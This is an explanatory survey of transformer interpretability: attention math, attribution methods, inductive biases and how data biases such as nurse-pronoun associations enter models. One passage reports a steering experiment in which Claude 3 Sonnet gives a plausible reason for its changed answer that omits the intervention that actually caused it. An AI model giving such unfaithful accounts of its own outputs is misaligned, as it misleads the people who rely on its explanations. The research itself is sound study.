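# Explaining the decisions of transformer models: weak built-in assumptions, biases learned from data, and what interpretability research has found

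## What is a transformer, and what counts as an explanation of its decision?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by repeatedly mixing information between its items. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Transformers have since become the dominant architecture for language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again.

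Engineers design the form of this computation, and training sets the numbers in it by adjusting them gradually until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do and why a model gives a particular output.

### One sentence through a transformer

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that" to study gender bias in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The prompt doesn't specify the nurse's gender, but the model still has to assign some probability to each of "she" and "he".

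Software first splits the text into tokens, the units of input. Here each word is one token, though a rare word would be split into several. A learned table holds a vector, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The model adds information about position, because attention by itself carries almost no information about word order. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 entries. Every position then has a running vector, and each component of the network adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

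A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. Several attention heads work in parallel (eight per layer in the original), and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents what sort of information would be useful at a position. The key represents what sort of information a position has to offer, and the value is the content that the head passes on when query and key match. In one line:

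Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The head takes the dot product of a query with every key, which gives one score per position, and divides each score by √d. Softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, giving weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. Suppose the scaled scores at "that" are 2 for "nurse" and 0 for each of the other three positions. Then "nurse" gets a weight of 0.71 and the others just under 0.10 each, so what the head adds at "that" comes mostly from "nurse".

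Dividing by √d keeps typical scores from growing as the vectors get longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a region where its slope is close to zero and training stalls. Language models also mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, so "nurse" can draw on "The" and on itself but not on "said".

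The feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, which expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original), sets negative entries to zero and reduces the result to the original size. Each of the 2,048 intermediate entries is an MLP neuron. Since MLPs don't move information between positions, and the prediction comes from the vector at "that", the word "nurse" can influence the pronoun only through attention. A transformer with no layers would pass the embedding straight to the output, so it could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct route also exists in every larger model, where it often seems to store pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

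After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector h at "that" with a learned vector u for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and one more softmax turns them into probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream out as a plain sum:

h = embedding + the outputs of all attention layers + the outputs of all MLP layers

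The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which for a fixed input mostly reweights the terms.

### The decision as a difference

A transformer language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so explaining its decision requires specifying what is to be explained, such as why it preferred one token to another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Standard methods tend to identify "from" as the input word that mattered most. This is partly right, since "from" calls for a verb in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the most important word was "dog". When they compared "barking" with "walking",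 it was "stop". These contrastive explanations also helped people predict which word the model would choose.

For the nurse the natural contrast is "she" against "he", and the decision is then a single number:

D = log p(she) − log p(he)

A positive D means that "she" is more probable than "he", a negative D means the reverse, and zero means they are equally probable. In the worked example of Vig and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent after "The nurse said that", so D is about 1.98 in natural logarithms. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 2.4 and 31.5 percent, and D to about −2.57. In the nurse example, almost three quarters of the probability goes to other words, so D shows which pronoun is more likely than the other, not whether either is likely to appear.

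The two probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when we subtract their logarithms, so D equals the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Each logit is a dot product with h, which gives D = (u_she − u_he) · h. Because h is a sum, D is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each head and each MLP layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than raw probabilities for that reason. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the network contributes. However, D can rise because "she" became likelier or because "he" became less likely, so a careful experimenter checks both probabilities.

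GPT-2 is an old, small model, but the association also appears in other models. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a story opens with "the nurse and his partner" at the altar. Most continuations kept the nurse male, but a smaller share made the nurse a woman, typically by introducing a new male character for her to meet.

### Three meanings of "why"

"Why did the model produce *she*?" can be a question about the input, the computation or the training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare the three in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. In each case, a method scores a list of candidates for a given output, and the only difference is whether those candidates are parts of the input, parts of the model or training examples.

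Input attribution scores the tokens of the prompt. The simplest method changes or removes a token and measures the change in D. Swapping "nurse" for "man" changes D by about 4.5, so the noun matters. It is less clear how much of that change is due to "nurse", because "man" itself makes "he" much more likely, and a swap to "person" would give a different figure. Any score of this kind depends on the comparison the experimenter chooses.

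Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as heads, neurons and whole layers. In this example, it might identify the heads that carried information from "nurse" to "that" and the MLP layers that turned it into a higher logit for "she". Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's internal workings, looks for explanations of this kind.

Data attribution scores the training examples by their effect on D. The most direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model from scratch and measure how D changes. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million web pages, so scoring every page this way would take about 8 million retrainings. Researchers therefore use approximations.

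Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields have developed separately without good reason, since all of them perturb something, take gradients (the slope of the output under a tiny change) or fit a simple linear model around the case at hand. They may well be right about the methods, but the answers are not interchangeable. Someone who knows that "nurse" mattered still does not know which heads were involved, and a complete account of the heads would not show which web pages taught the model to associate nurses with women.

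### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose someone explains the output like this: the model produced "she" because most nurses are women. Most readers would accept that. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would call the explanation plausible, meaning that it convinces people, and would ask separately whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The model might have relied on the statistics of "nurse", or it might favour "she" after "said that" whatever the noun. The plausible sentence would sound equally good in both cases. (The swap to "man" happens to rule out the second possibility, and it took an experiment to do so.)

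*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, in which the model's explanation differed from the actual cause of its output. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model normally offered five completions, three with feminine pronouns and two with "he". The researchers then found an internal direction that they labelled "gender bias awareness" and held it at five times its usual maximum. The model now answered that such a sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun, because nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. This is a reasonable remark about English usage, but it does not explain why the answer changed, because it leaves out the researchers' intervention, which caused the change.

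Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing a convincing explanation with a faithful one is dangerous where people act on explanations. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

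Human judges cannot score faithfulness by eye, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation exists for a large network, because any explanation simplifies and so will differ somewhere from what it explains. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs. This graded standard is the sensible one, but they offer no formula for how much faithfulness is enough.

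### Correlation, intervention and the basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its limits in *Probing Classifiers*. In the nurse example, researchers could collect the vectors at "that" for hundreds of occupations and train a probe to tell stereotypically female occupations from stereotypically male ones. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it to choose a pronoun. For this reason, Vig and colleagues count probing as evidence of correlation only.

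Showing use requires an intervention. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measures the change in D. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The man said that", saves the output of one head, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The nurse said that". If D drops from 1.98 towards −2.57, that head carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching in this direction tests whether the head's normal output is necessary for the preference for "she". Inserting the nurse output into the run on "man" tests whether it is sufficient to produce that preference. A head can pass one test and fail the other.

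They disagree, for instance, when two heads do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some networks also contain backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70 percent of what was lost, so ablation revealed only the remaining 30 percent.

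Still, as Vig and colleagues note, an experimenter can run the same sentence through a language model with and without a change and compare the results, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Many popular input attribution methods do not use this kind of comparison. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies all gradient-based methods as measures of association relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

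Researchers use these tools to look for features and circuits. A feature is a property that the model encodes in its activations, often as a direction in vector space; "this person is probably a woman" might be one, and the direction in Claude 3 Sonnet is another. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if the activation predicts the property and changing the activation changes the associated behaviour. A circuit is a subset of components, together with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. A toy circuit for the nurse, tidier than real ones, would consist of a head that copies a gender feature from "nurse" to "that" and a few MLP neurons that convert it into a higher logit for "she".

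### The claim to be tested

The formulas above contain nothing about nurses, pronouns or grammar, and before training, the vectors for "nurse" and "man" differ only by chance. The transformer "makes few assumptions about structural information of data", according to a survey by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021). A convolutional network, long the standard for images, by contrast applies the same small filter at every location, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. Such assumptions, called structural priors, favour some solutions over others before the network has processed any data.

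A common argument is that a model with few structural priors must get more of its behavior from its training data, and that learned behavior is harder to explain than designed behavior. The design is documented, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what the model learned. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The first step has some support. Lin and colleagues observed that transformers overfit easily when data is scarce, as one would expect of a design that leaves much to the data. The second step is weaker. The remark by Barez and colleagues is about neural networks in general, and a convolutional network's filters are learned numbers too, so the difficulty may have little to do with how few priors the transformer has. Parts of the transformer's design also make it easier to explain. The residual stream is a sum, so D splits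 into one term per component, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. If the argument is right, transformers with more built-in structure should be easier to explain than transformers with less, on the same tasks and by the same standard of faithfulness.

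## Which assumptions about data does the transformer build in?

A convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image. The filter's size builds in locality, since each unit receives input only from nearby positions, and its reuse builds in translation equivariance, since a layer's output shifts when the image does. A recurrent network, the usual design for text before the transformer, processes a sequence one item at a time. It updates a single vector, the hidden state, by the same rule at every step. This builds in the order of the sequence and the assumption that one vector can summarise everything so far.

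Self-attention has neither constraint. Without position information or a mask, any position can draw on any other, and content alone determines how much. Lin and colleagues compare how many steps each of the three designs needs to pass information between two positions. One attention layer connects any two positions directly. In a recurrent network, the number of steps grows with the length of the sequence. A stack of convolutions also needs more layers for longer inputs, but the number grows slowly.

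*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and treats the 196 patches as if they were words. A 3 by 3 convolution over that grid would link each patch to itself and its eight neighbours (fewer at the border), using the same filter at every position and for every picture. One attention head instead computes 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights, and recomputes them for each picture. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the paper, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, which makes about 5.5 million attention weights per picture.

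The model computes those 5.5 million numbers from query and key matrices instead of storing them. These matrices and the feed-forward network are the same at every position. The rule for processing a token therefore doesn't depend on its position, which is one structural prior that even the bare transformer contains.

### Why word order has to come from outside

A transformer with no position information and no mask can't represent who bit whom in "dog bites man", because it computes the same three vectors for "man bites dog". Suppose the scaled scores at "bites" in one attention head are 1 for "dog", 0 for "bites" and 2 for "man". Softmax turns them into weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the three value vectors. Swapping "dog" and "man" doesn't change the query at "bites" or any word's key or value, so the weighted sum stays the same. The outputs at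 "dog" and "man" are unchanged for the same reason, so every later layer starts from the same three vectors.

*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version, f(XP) = f(X)P, where the columns of X are the token vectors and P is any reordering. This property, called permutation equivariance, means that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and has no other effect.

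Designers supply position information to get around this. The vision transformer uses a learned vector for each of the 196 patch positions. At the start of training these vectors contain nothing about the layout of the grid, so the network has to learn, for example, that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. Training had also supplied part of the missing prior by making some heads in the early layers draw only on nearby patches, much as the first layers of a convolutional network do by design.

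### What the missing priors cost

Learning such structure takes data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), the models' accuracy was a few percentage points below that of similarly sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. After pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers approached or beat the best results of the time, and the researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The most informative comparison used random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million images, with the same training settings throughout. A small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more.

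Later work supports the claim that data can make up for missing priors, but the convolutional prior doesn't seem to become a handicap when data is plentiful. The convolutional networks in the early comparisons were old designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that, after large-scale pre-training, a modernised one performed as well as or better than transformers of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pre-trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and reached 90.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Published vision transformers with comparable or larger computing budgets had reached 90.2 to 90.5 percent.

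For small datasets, researchers have narrowed the gap by reintroducing the prior in another form. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how the designers of DeiT, a vision transformer meant for smaller datasets, trained it partly to imitate a convolutional network. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks that mimic convolution and reports a gain of two percentage points over comparable transformers trained on ImageNet alone.

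The vision results partly support the first step of the argument being tested. A transformer has to learn from data some of what a convolutional network has by design, but convolutional networks also learn a great deal from data. The family of networks that Smith and colleagues used reached at best 86.8 percent accuracy without extra data, 3.6 points below what it reached with large-scale pre-training. At that scale, it is hard to argue from accuracy that one design learns more from its data than the other.

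### What a transformer can represent

Yun and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, the transformer architecture rules out nothing. For any continuous function from sequences of n vectors to sequences of n vectors, some transformer approximates it as closely as one likes. Two attention heads of size one and four hidden units per layer are enough, provided the network can be as deep as necessary.

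The theorem requires inputs from a closed and bounded region and trainable position encodings. "Closely" refers to an average over inputs, so the error can still be large on a few of them. Without position encodings, the result holds only for permutation-equivariant functions.

The proof divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes of side δ, and feed-forward layers round every input to a corner of its cube. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies both the token and the whole sequence it appears in, so the "I" in "I am happy" and the "I" in "I am Bob" get different numbers. Finally, more feed-forward layers map each number to the required output. The result is a lookup table whose number of layers grows as n(1/δ)^(dn), where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's vector. For three tokens with two entries each and cubes of side 0.1, that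 is about 3 million layers. Yun and colleagues show that in the worst case no construction can avoid this exponential growth.

Even this guarantee can fail, depending on how the model encodes position. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) surveys later results, including one on relative position encodings, which adjust attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. Applying these encodings inside the softmax can prevent the network from approximating some continuous functions. For example, if all the tokens in a sequence are identical, their values are identical too, so every weighted average of those values is the same, and the network cannot compute each token's position.

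The larger limitation of such theorems, as Abbasi and Hooshmand note, is that they don't establish which function training will find. They cover every continuous function, including wrong ones that fit the training data. Any finite dataset is compatible with a vast number of functions, so something has to select among them. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes inductive bias as a prior over functions. By that definition, the transformer has many priors, though few are as easy to state as "nearby pixels belong together".

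### Low sensitivity and symmetry

One known tendency concerns how much the output changes when a single token changes. For a function of several bits, the sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. The parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) changes with every flip, so its sensitivity is 3 at every input. The majority vote of three bits changes only when the vote is two to one and one of the two winning bits flips, so its sensitivity is 2 on six of the eight inputs and 0 on the other two, which averages to 1.5.

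Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the measure to real data by randomly perturbing one token or image patch at a time. Transformers were less sensitive than convolutional and plain feed-forward networks on image tasks, and less sensitive than LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on language tasks. LSTMs were also more sensitive to recent tokens, while the transformers' sensitivity was roughly even across the input. The less sensitive models were more robust to corrupted images, and adding a training term that further lowered their sensitivity made them even more robust. The paper's proof covers only a simplified attention without softmax, so the evidence for real transformers comes mainly from the measurements.

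This tendency toward low sensitivity affects input attribution by removal. If a decision depends a little on many tokens, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the method gives only small scores. But sensitivity is low only on average, and a single token can still have a large effect. Swapping "nurse" for "man" changed GPT-2's preference between the pronouns by about 4.5 in D.

Transformers also lean towards functions that ignore word order, even with position encodings. In *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024) studied a single transformer block in the limit of infinite width, where training amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior that can be written explicitly. At the start of training, the position vectors are random and independent, so on average all positions in the context are equivalent except the last, where the model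 makes its prediction. The easiest functions to learn are therefore those that give the same answer for every ordering of the context, such as a count of how often a word occurs.

Functions that depend on order take more examples to learn. Lavie and colleagues sort them by k, roughly the number of positions the function has to tell apart at once, and show that the number of examples needed typically grows at least as fast as L^k for a context of L tokens. At L = 100, this means 100 examples for k = 1 and 10,000 for k = 2, up to a constant factor. The block they analysed has no residual connections or layer normalisation, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for a working language model. The prior may still suit text reasonably well. Lavie and colleagues found signs of an approximate permutation symmetry in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a reader can guess a lot about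 a passage from its words in any order.

### The causal mask favours early tokens

The causal mask gives language models another prior. It blocks attention to later positions, which stops the model from copying the answer during training. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the mask also turns a network in which every position connects to every other into one where information flows only forwards, and this gives early tokens an advantage.

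The phrase "The nurse said that" shows the effect. Suppose every head spreads its attention evenly over the positions open to it. After one layer, the vector at "that" is an equal mixture of the four tokens, with 25 percent from "The". In the next layer, "that" again averages four vectors, all of which now contain "The" because it comes first. Its position alone raises its share to 52 percent after two layers and 72 percent after three, while the share of "that" falls to 6 percent and then below 2 percent.

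Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token's share of the context tends to 1 as layers accumulate, whatever the text contains. This happens because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every token keeps some connection to the first one. They suggest that attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights regardless of their meaning, have the same origin. The theorem applies to networks made only of attention. A real transformer also has a residual stream that carries each token's own vector forward unchanged, which should considerably slow the shift toward the first token.

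Position encodings can counteract the bias towards early tokens. A decay mask subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, so a single layer favours recent tokens. Over t layers the two effects combine, and the most influential token lies about t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. With m = 0.5, that is 15 positions after 10 layers and 46 after 30. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, have a similar but much weaker effect. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes position encodings, which are how attention represents order, from position bias, which concerns how the architecture processes it.

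To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on a retrieval task in which the right answer was equally likely to be at any position. The trained networks still favoured early positions, and deeper ones did so more. Since the data contained no such regularity, this is strong evidence that the preference is built into the architecture. The training data also mattered. Language models are often worse at finding information in the middle of a long text than at either end, and the small networks showed this pattern only when their training data favoured both ends.

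### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Some tasks require a model to track a state that changes step by step, such as the position of pieces on a chessboard. A recurrent network suits these tasks because it has to update its hidden state as it reads each new item. A transformer can instead look back over the whole input at every position, and its design does not favour learning a rule that it can apply repeatedly.

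Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how this affects the amount of training data a model needs. Over more than 200,000 training runs, they taught small networks to add numbers modulo m, which means keeping a total that wraps round like a clock, and searched for the smallest training set that was enough. For m = 2 and sequences of up to 10 numbers, with only the final answer as feedback, an LSTM needed 21 examples and a six-layer transformer needed 549. With up to 20 numbers, the LSTM needed 64, and the transformer failed even with the largest training set.

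The number of examples a model needed depended heavily on the form of the feedback. For m = 5 and up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it learned to write out the running totals after the input, and about 2 million when it had to give each total as soon as the corresponding number arrived. Written steps help because the model can draw on its own earlier output. For a simple recurrent network, 10 examples were enough in the step-by-step format. But when the totals were written out after the input, the LSTM, which is also recurrent, needed far more examples than the transformer, about 68,000, because it had to remember the entire input first.

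Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked whether a transformer learns one method for all lengths or a separate method for each. They divided the total number of examples that separate models needed, one model per length, by the number that a single model needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that practice at one length helps with others. The ratio was well above 1 for recurrent networks in the formats that suited them, but around 1 or lower for transformers. With written-out steps, the transformer ratio fell to 0.28, so one joint model needed about three and a half times as much data as all the separate models combined. The models with high ratios were also the ones that could handle sequences longer than any in training.

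If this is right, one algorithm may not be enough to explain a transformer, since the mechanism it uses on sequences of ten items might not be the one it uses on eleven. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from counting training examples and not from looking inside the networks. The networks were also small and trained from scratch on artificial tasks. It is not yet known whether a large language model, trained on sequences of many lengths, also learns separate solutions for different lengths.

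### One set of biases for every task?

Because transformers are widely used for text, images and speech, some researchers suppose that the models' priors are generic enough to suit almost any real data. Teney and colleagues tested this by changing the priors. They replaced the softmax and the function that each MLP neuron applies to its input with flexible curves, and fitted these curves to one task. Then they froze the curves and used them in new models trained from scratch, on the same task or another.

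The tailored designs brought large gains on simple algorithmic tasks. Training was two to three times faster on four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, and on several tasks the wide differences between random starting points disappeared. But the gains rarely carried over except between closely related tasks, such as addition and addition with the digits reversed, and many of the designs did worse than the ordinary transformer on other tasks. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small but transferred well between datasets.

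Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard design suits natural language better than code, and suits algorithmic tasks badly. That counts against calling the transformer neutral, because a design with no priors would have none that could fit a task badly. They didn't try to fit one set of curves to many tasks at once, so it isn't clear whether a design must trade breadth for specialisation.

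### Linear and hierarchical rules of grammar

The most debated prior for language concerns sentence structure. To turn "The nurse who can sing will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who has only seen simpler sentences could also conclude that the first auxiliary moves, which would give "Can the nurse who sing will leave?". The first rule is hierarchical and the second is linear, but both give the same result for every simple sentence, so the learner needs a prior to choose between them.

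Petty and Frank (*Transformers Generalize Linearly*, 2021) trained small transformers on data that was ambiguous in just this way, then tested them on sentences where the two rules differ. No network of any type got the full questions right, so Petty and Frank scored only the first word. The median transformer chose the hierarchically correct word 0.03 percent of the time, against 32.9 percent for one type of recurrent network. The transformers also followed linear rules when putting verbs into the present tense, negating sentences and working out whom "himself" refers to. Recurrent networks mostly did the same, although a plain LSTM reached a median of 65.8 percent on "himself". Petty and Frank attribute the good grammar of large transformers mainly to their huge training sets.

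The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training as cleanly as the title suggests. Training ran for at most 100 passes through the data and stopped early once progress stalled. In later experiments, transformers learned hierarchical rules when they were trained for much longer or with a different objective. The preference for linear rules therefore seems to depend on both the architecture and how it is trained.

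## How do regularities and biases in training data become part of the model?

At each position in the training text, a language model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for that prediction is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the text, called the cross-entropy.

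Suppose that "The nurse said that" occurs thousands of times in the training text, followed by "she" in 80 percent of cases and "he" in the other 20 percent. If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

An even split (q = 0.5) gives a loss of 0.69. Near certainty (q = 0.99) gives 0.93, because each "he" adds so much loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when q = 0.8. The model's preference D is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Training has matched the model to the frequencies in its data, and the calculation would be the same whether the imbalance came from facts about nursing, stereotypes or an accident in how someone collected the text.

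### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A model with q = 0.8 reproduces the imbalance in its data. If software samples from the model's probabilities, about 80 of every 100 continuations will contain "she". Always picking the most likely token amplifies the bias without changing the model, because all 100 continuations will then contain "she".

Many systems use a setting between these two, dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the final softmax. The preference D becomes D/T, so at T = 0.5 it doubles to 2.77 and the share of "she" rises to 94 percent. Someone who studied only the outputs could therefore blame the training data for an imbalance that the sampling settings partly created.

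GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent, so "she" gets 88 percent of their combined probability. Whether this amplifies a pattern in the training data depends on how often each pronoun followed similar phrases there, which can't be determined from D alone. The share of women among real nurses is a different comparison, since writers don't mention male and female nurses in proportion to their numbers.

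### When the data fits several rules

The calculation assumed a phrase that occurs thousands of times in the training data. Most longer prompts occur there once or never, so the model has to generalise from other text. When several rules fit that text equally well, the transformer's priors often do little to favour the rule people would want over a cue that happens to coincide with it. Small differences in the data can then determine which one the model learns.

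In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a small transformer to label pictures of handwritten characters, using a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight pictures, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth picture whose label the model had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could solve these sequences either by storing the labels in its weights or by finding the matching picture earlier in the sequence and copying its label. The second method, which uses examples in the prompt, is called in-context learning.

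Chan and colleagues determined which strategy a model had learned by testing it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, where only the context helps, and on familiar characters missing from the context, where only memory helps. The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the more the model used the context and the less it memorised. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect.

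In these experiments, the models usually learned either to memorise characters or to use the context, but they learned both when some characters were much more common than others. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item at rank x has a probability proportional to 1/x^α, with α close to 1. Chan and colleagues trained models on 12,800 classes of characters, including rotated and mirrored ones, and varied α. At α = 0, where all classes are equally common, the model learned only to use the context. At α = 1, where the ten most common classes make up about 29 percent of the data, the model memorised those classes and still used the context for new ones.

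The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never learned to use the context. The transformer's design makes in-context learning possible, but whether it develops depends on the statistics of the data. These were small models trained on images, so the exact values of α and burstiness may not carry over to large language models.

Chan and colleagues also noticed that some models first used the context and later shifted towards memory. Other researchers have since studied this shift, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cites their work, along with Reddy (2024) on why in-context learning depends on the data and appears abruptly, and Zucchet and colleagues (2025) on how repetition in the data affects the emergence of attention focused on a few tokens. If the strategy can change during training,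 explaining a model's behaviour may require knowing when training stopped as well as what the data contained.

### Frequency effects

Common patterns in text can influence a model's answer even when only one answer is correct. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the training objective and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is equally simple for every shift, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

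GPT-4 was also more accurate when the right answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51 percent of ciphers when the answer was likely and 13 percent when it was unlikely. It reversed lists of words with 97 percent accuracy when the result was likely and 53 percent when it was unlikely. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

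Such errors can arise in a system that combines evidence from the input with how common each answer is. For example, suppose the letters of a cipher favour the right sentence over a more familiar one by 20 to 1, but the familiar sentence is 100 times more common in text. Multiplying the odds puts the wrong sentence ahead by 5 to 1.

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps and learn from rewards for correct answers, make fewer of these errors. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model of this type. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, but did worse on the rare versions when they made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its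 accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. Some effects appeared only in the number of tokens o1 used. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

The rarity of a task had even less effect on later models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 possible shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini decoded 98.4 percent of the words, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. All the answers were likely strings of letters, so the test doesn't show whether unlikely answers still reduce accuracy.

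Model size also affects which skills a model learns from the same text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers inserted comparison and modular addition problems into the training data of OLMo models at controlled frequencies. The models ranged from 4 million to 4 billion parameters (learned numbers), and the larger ones learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not.

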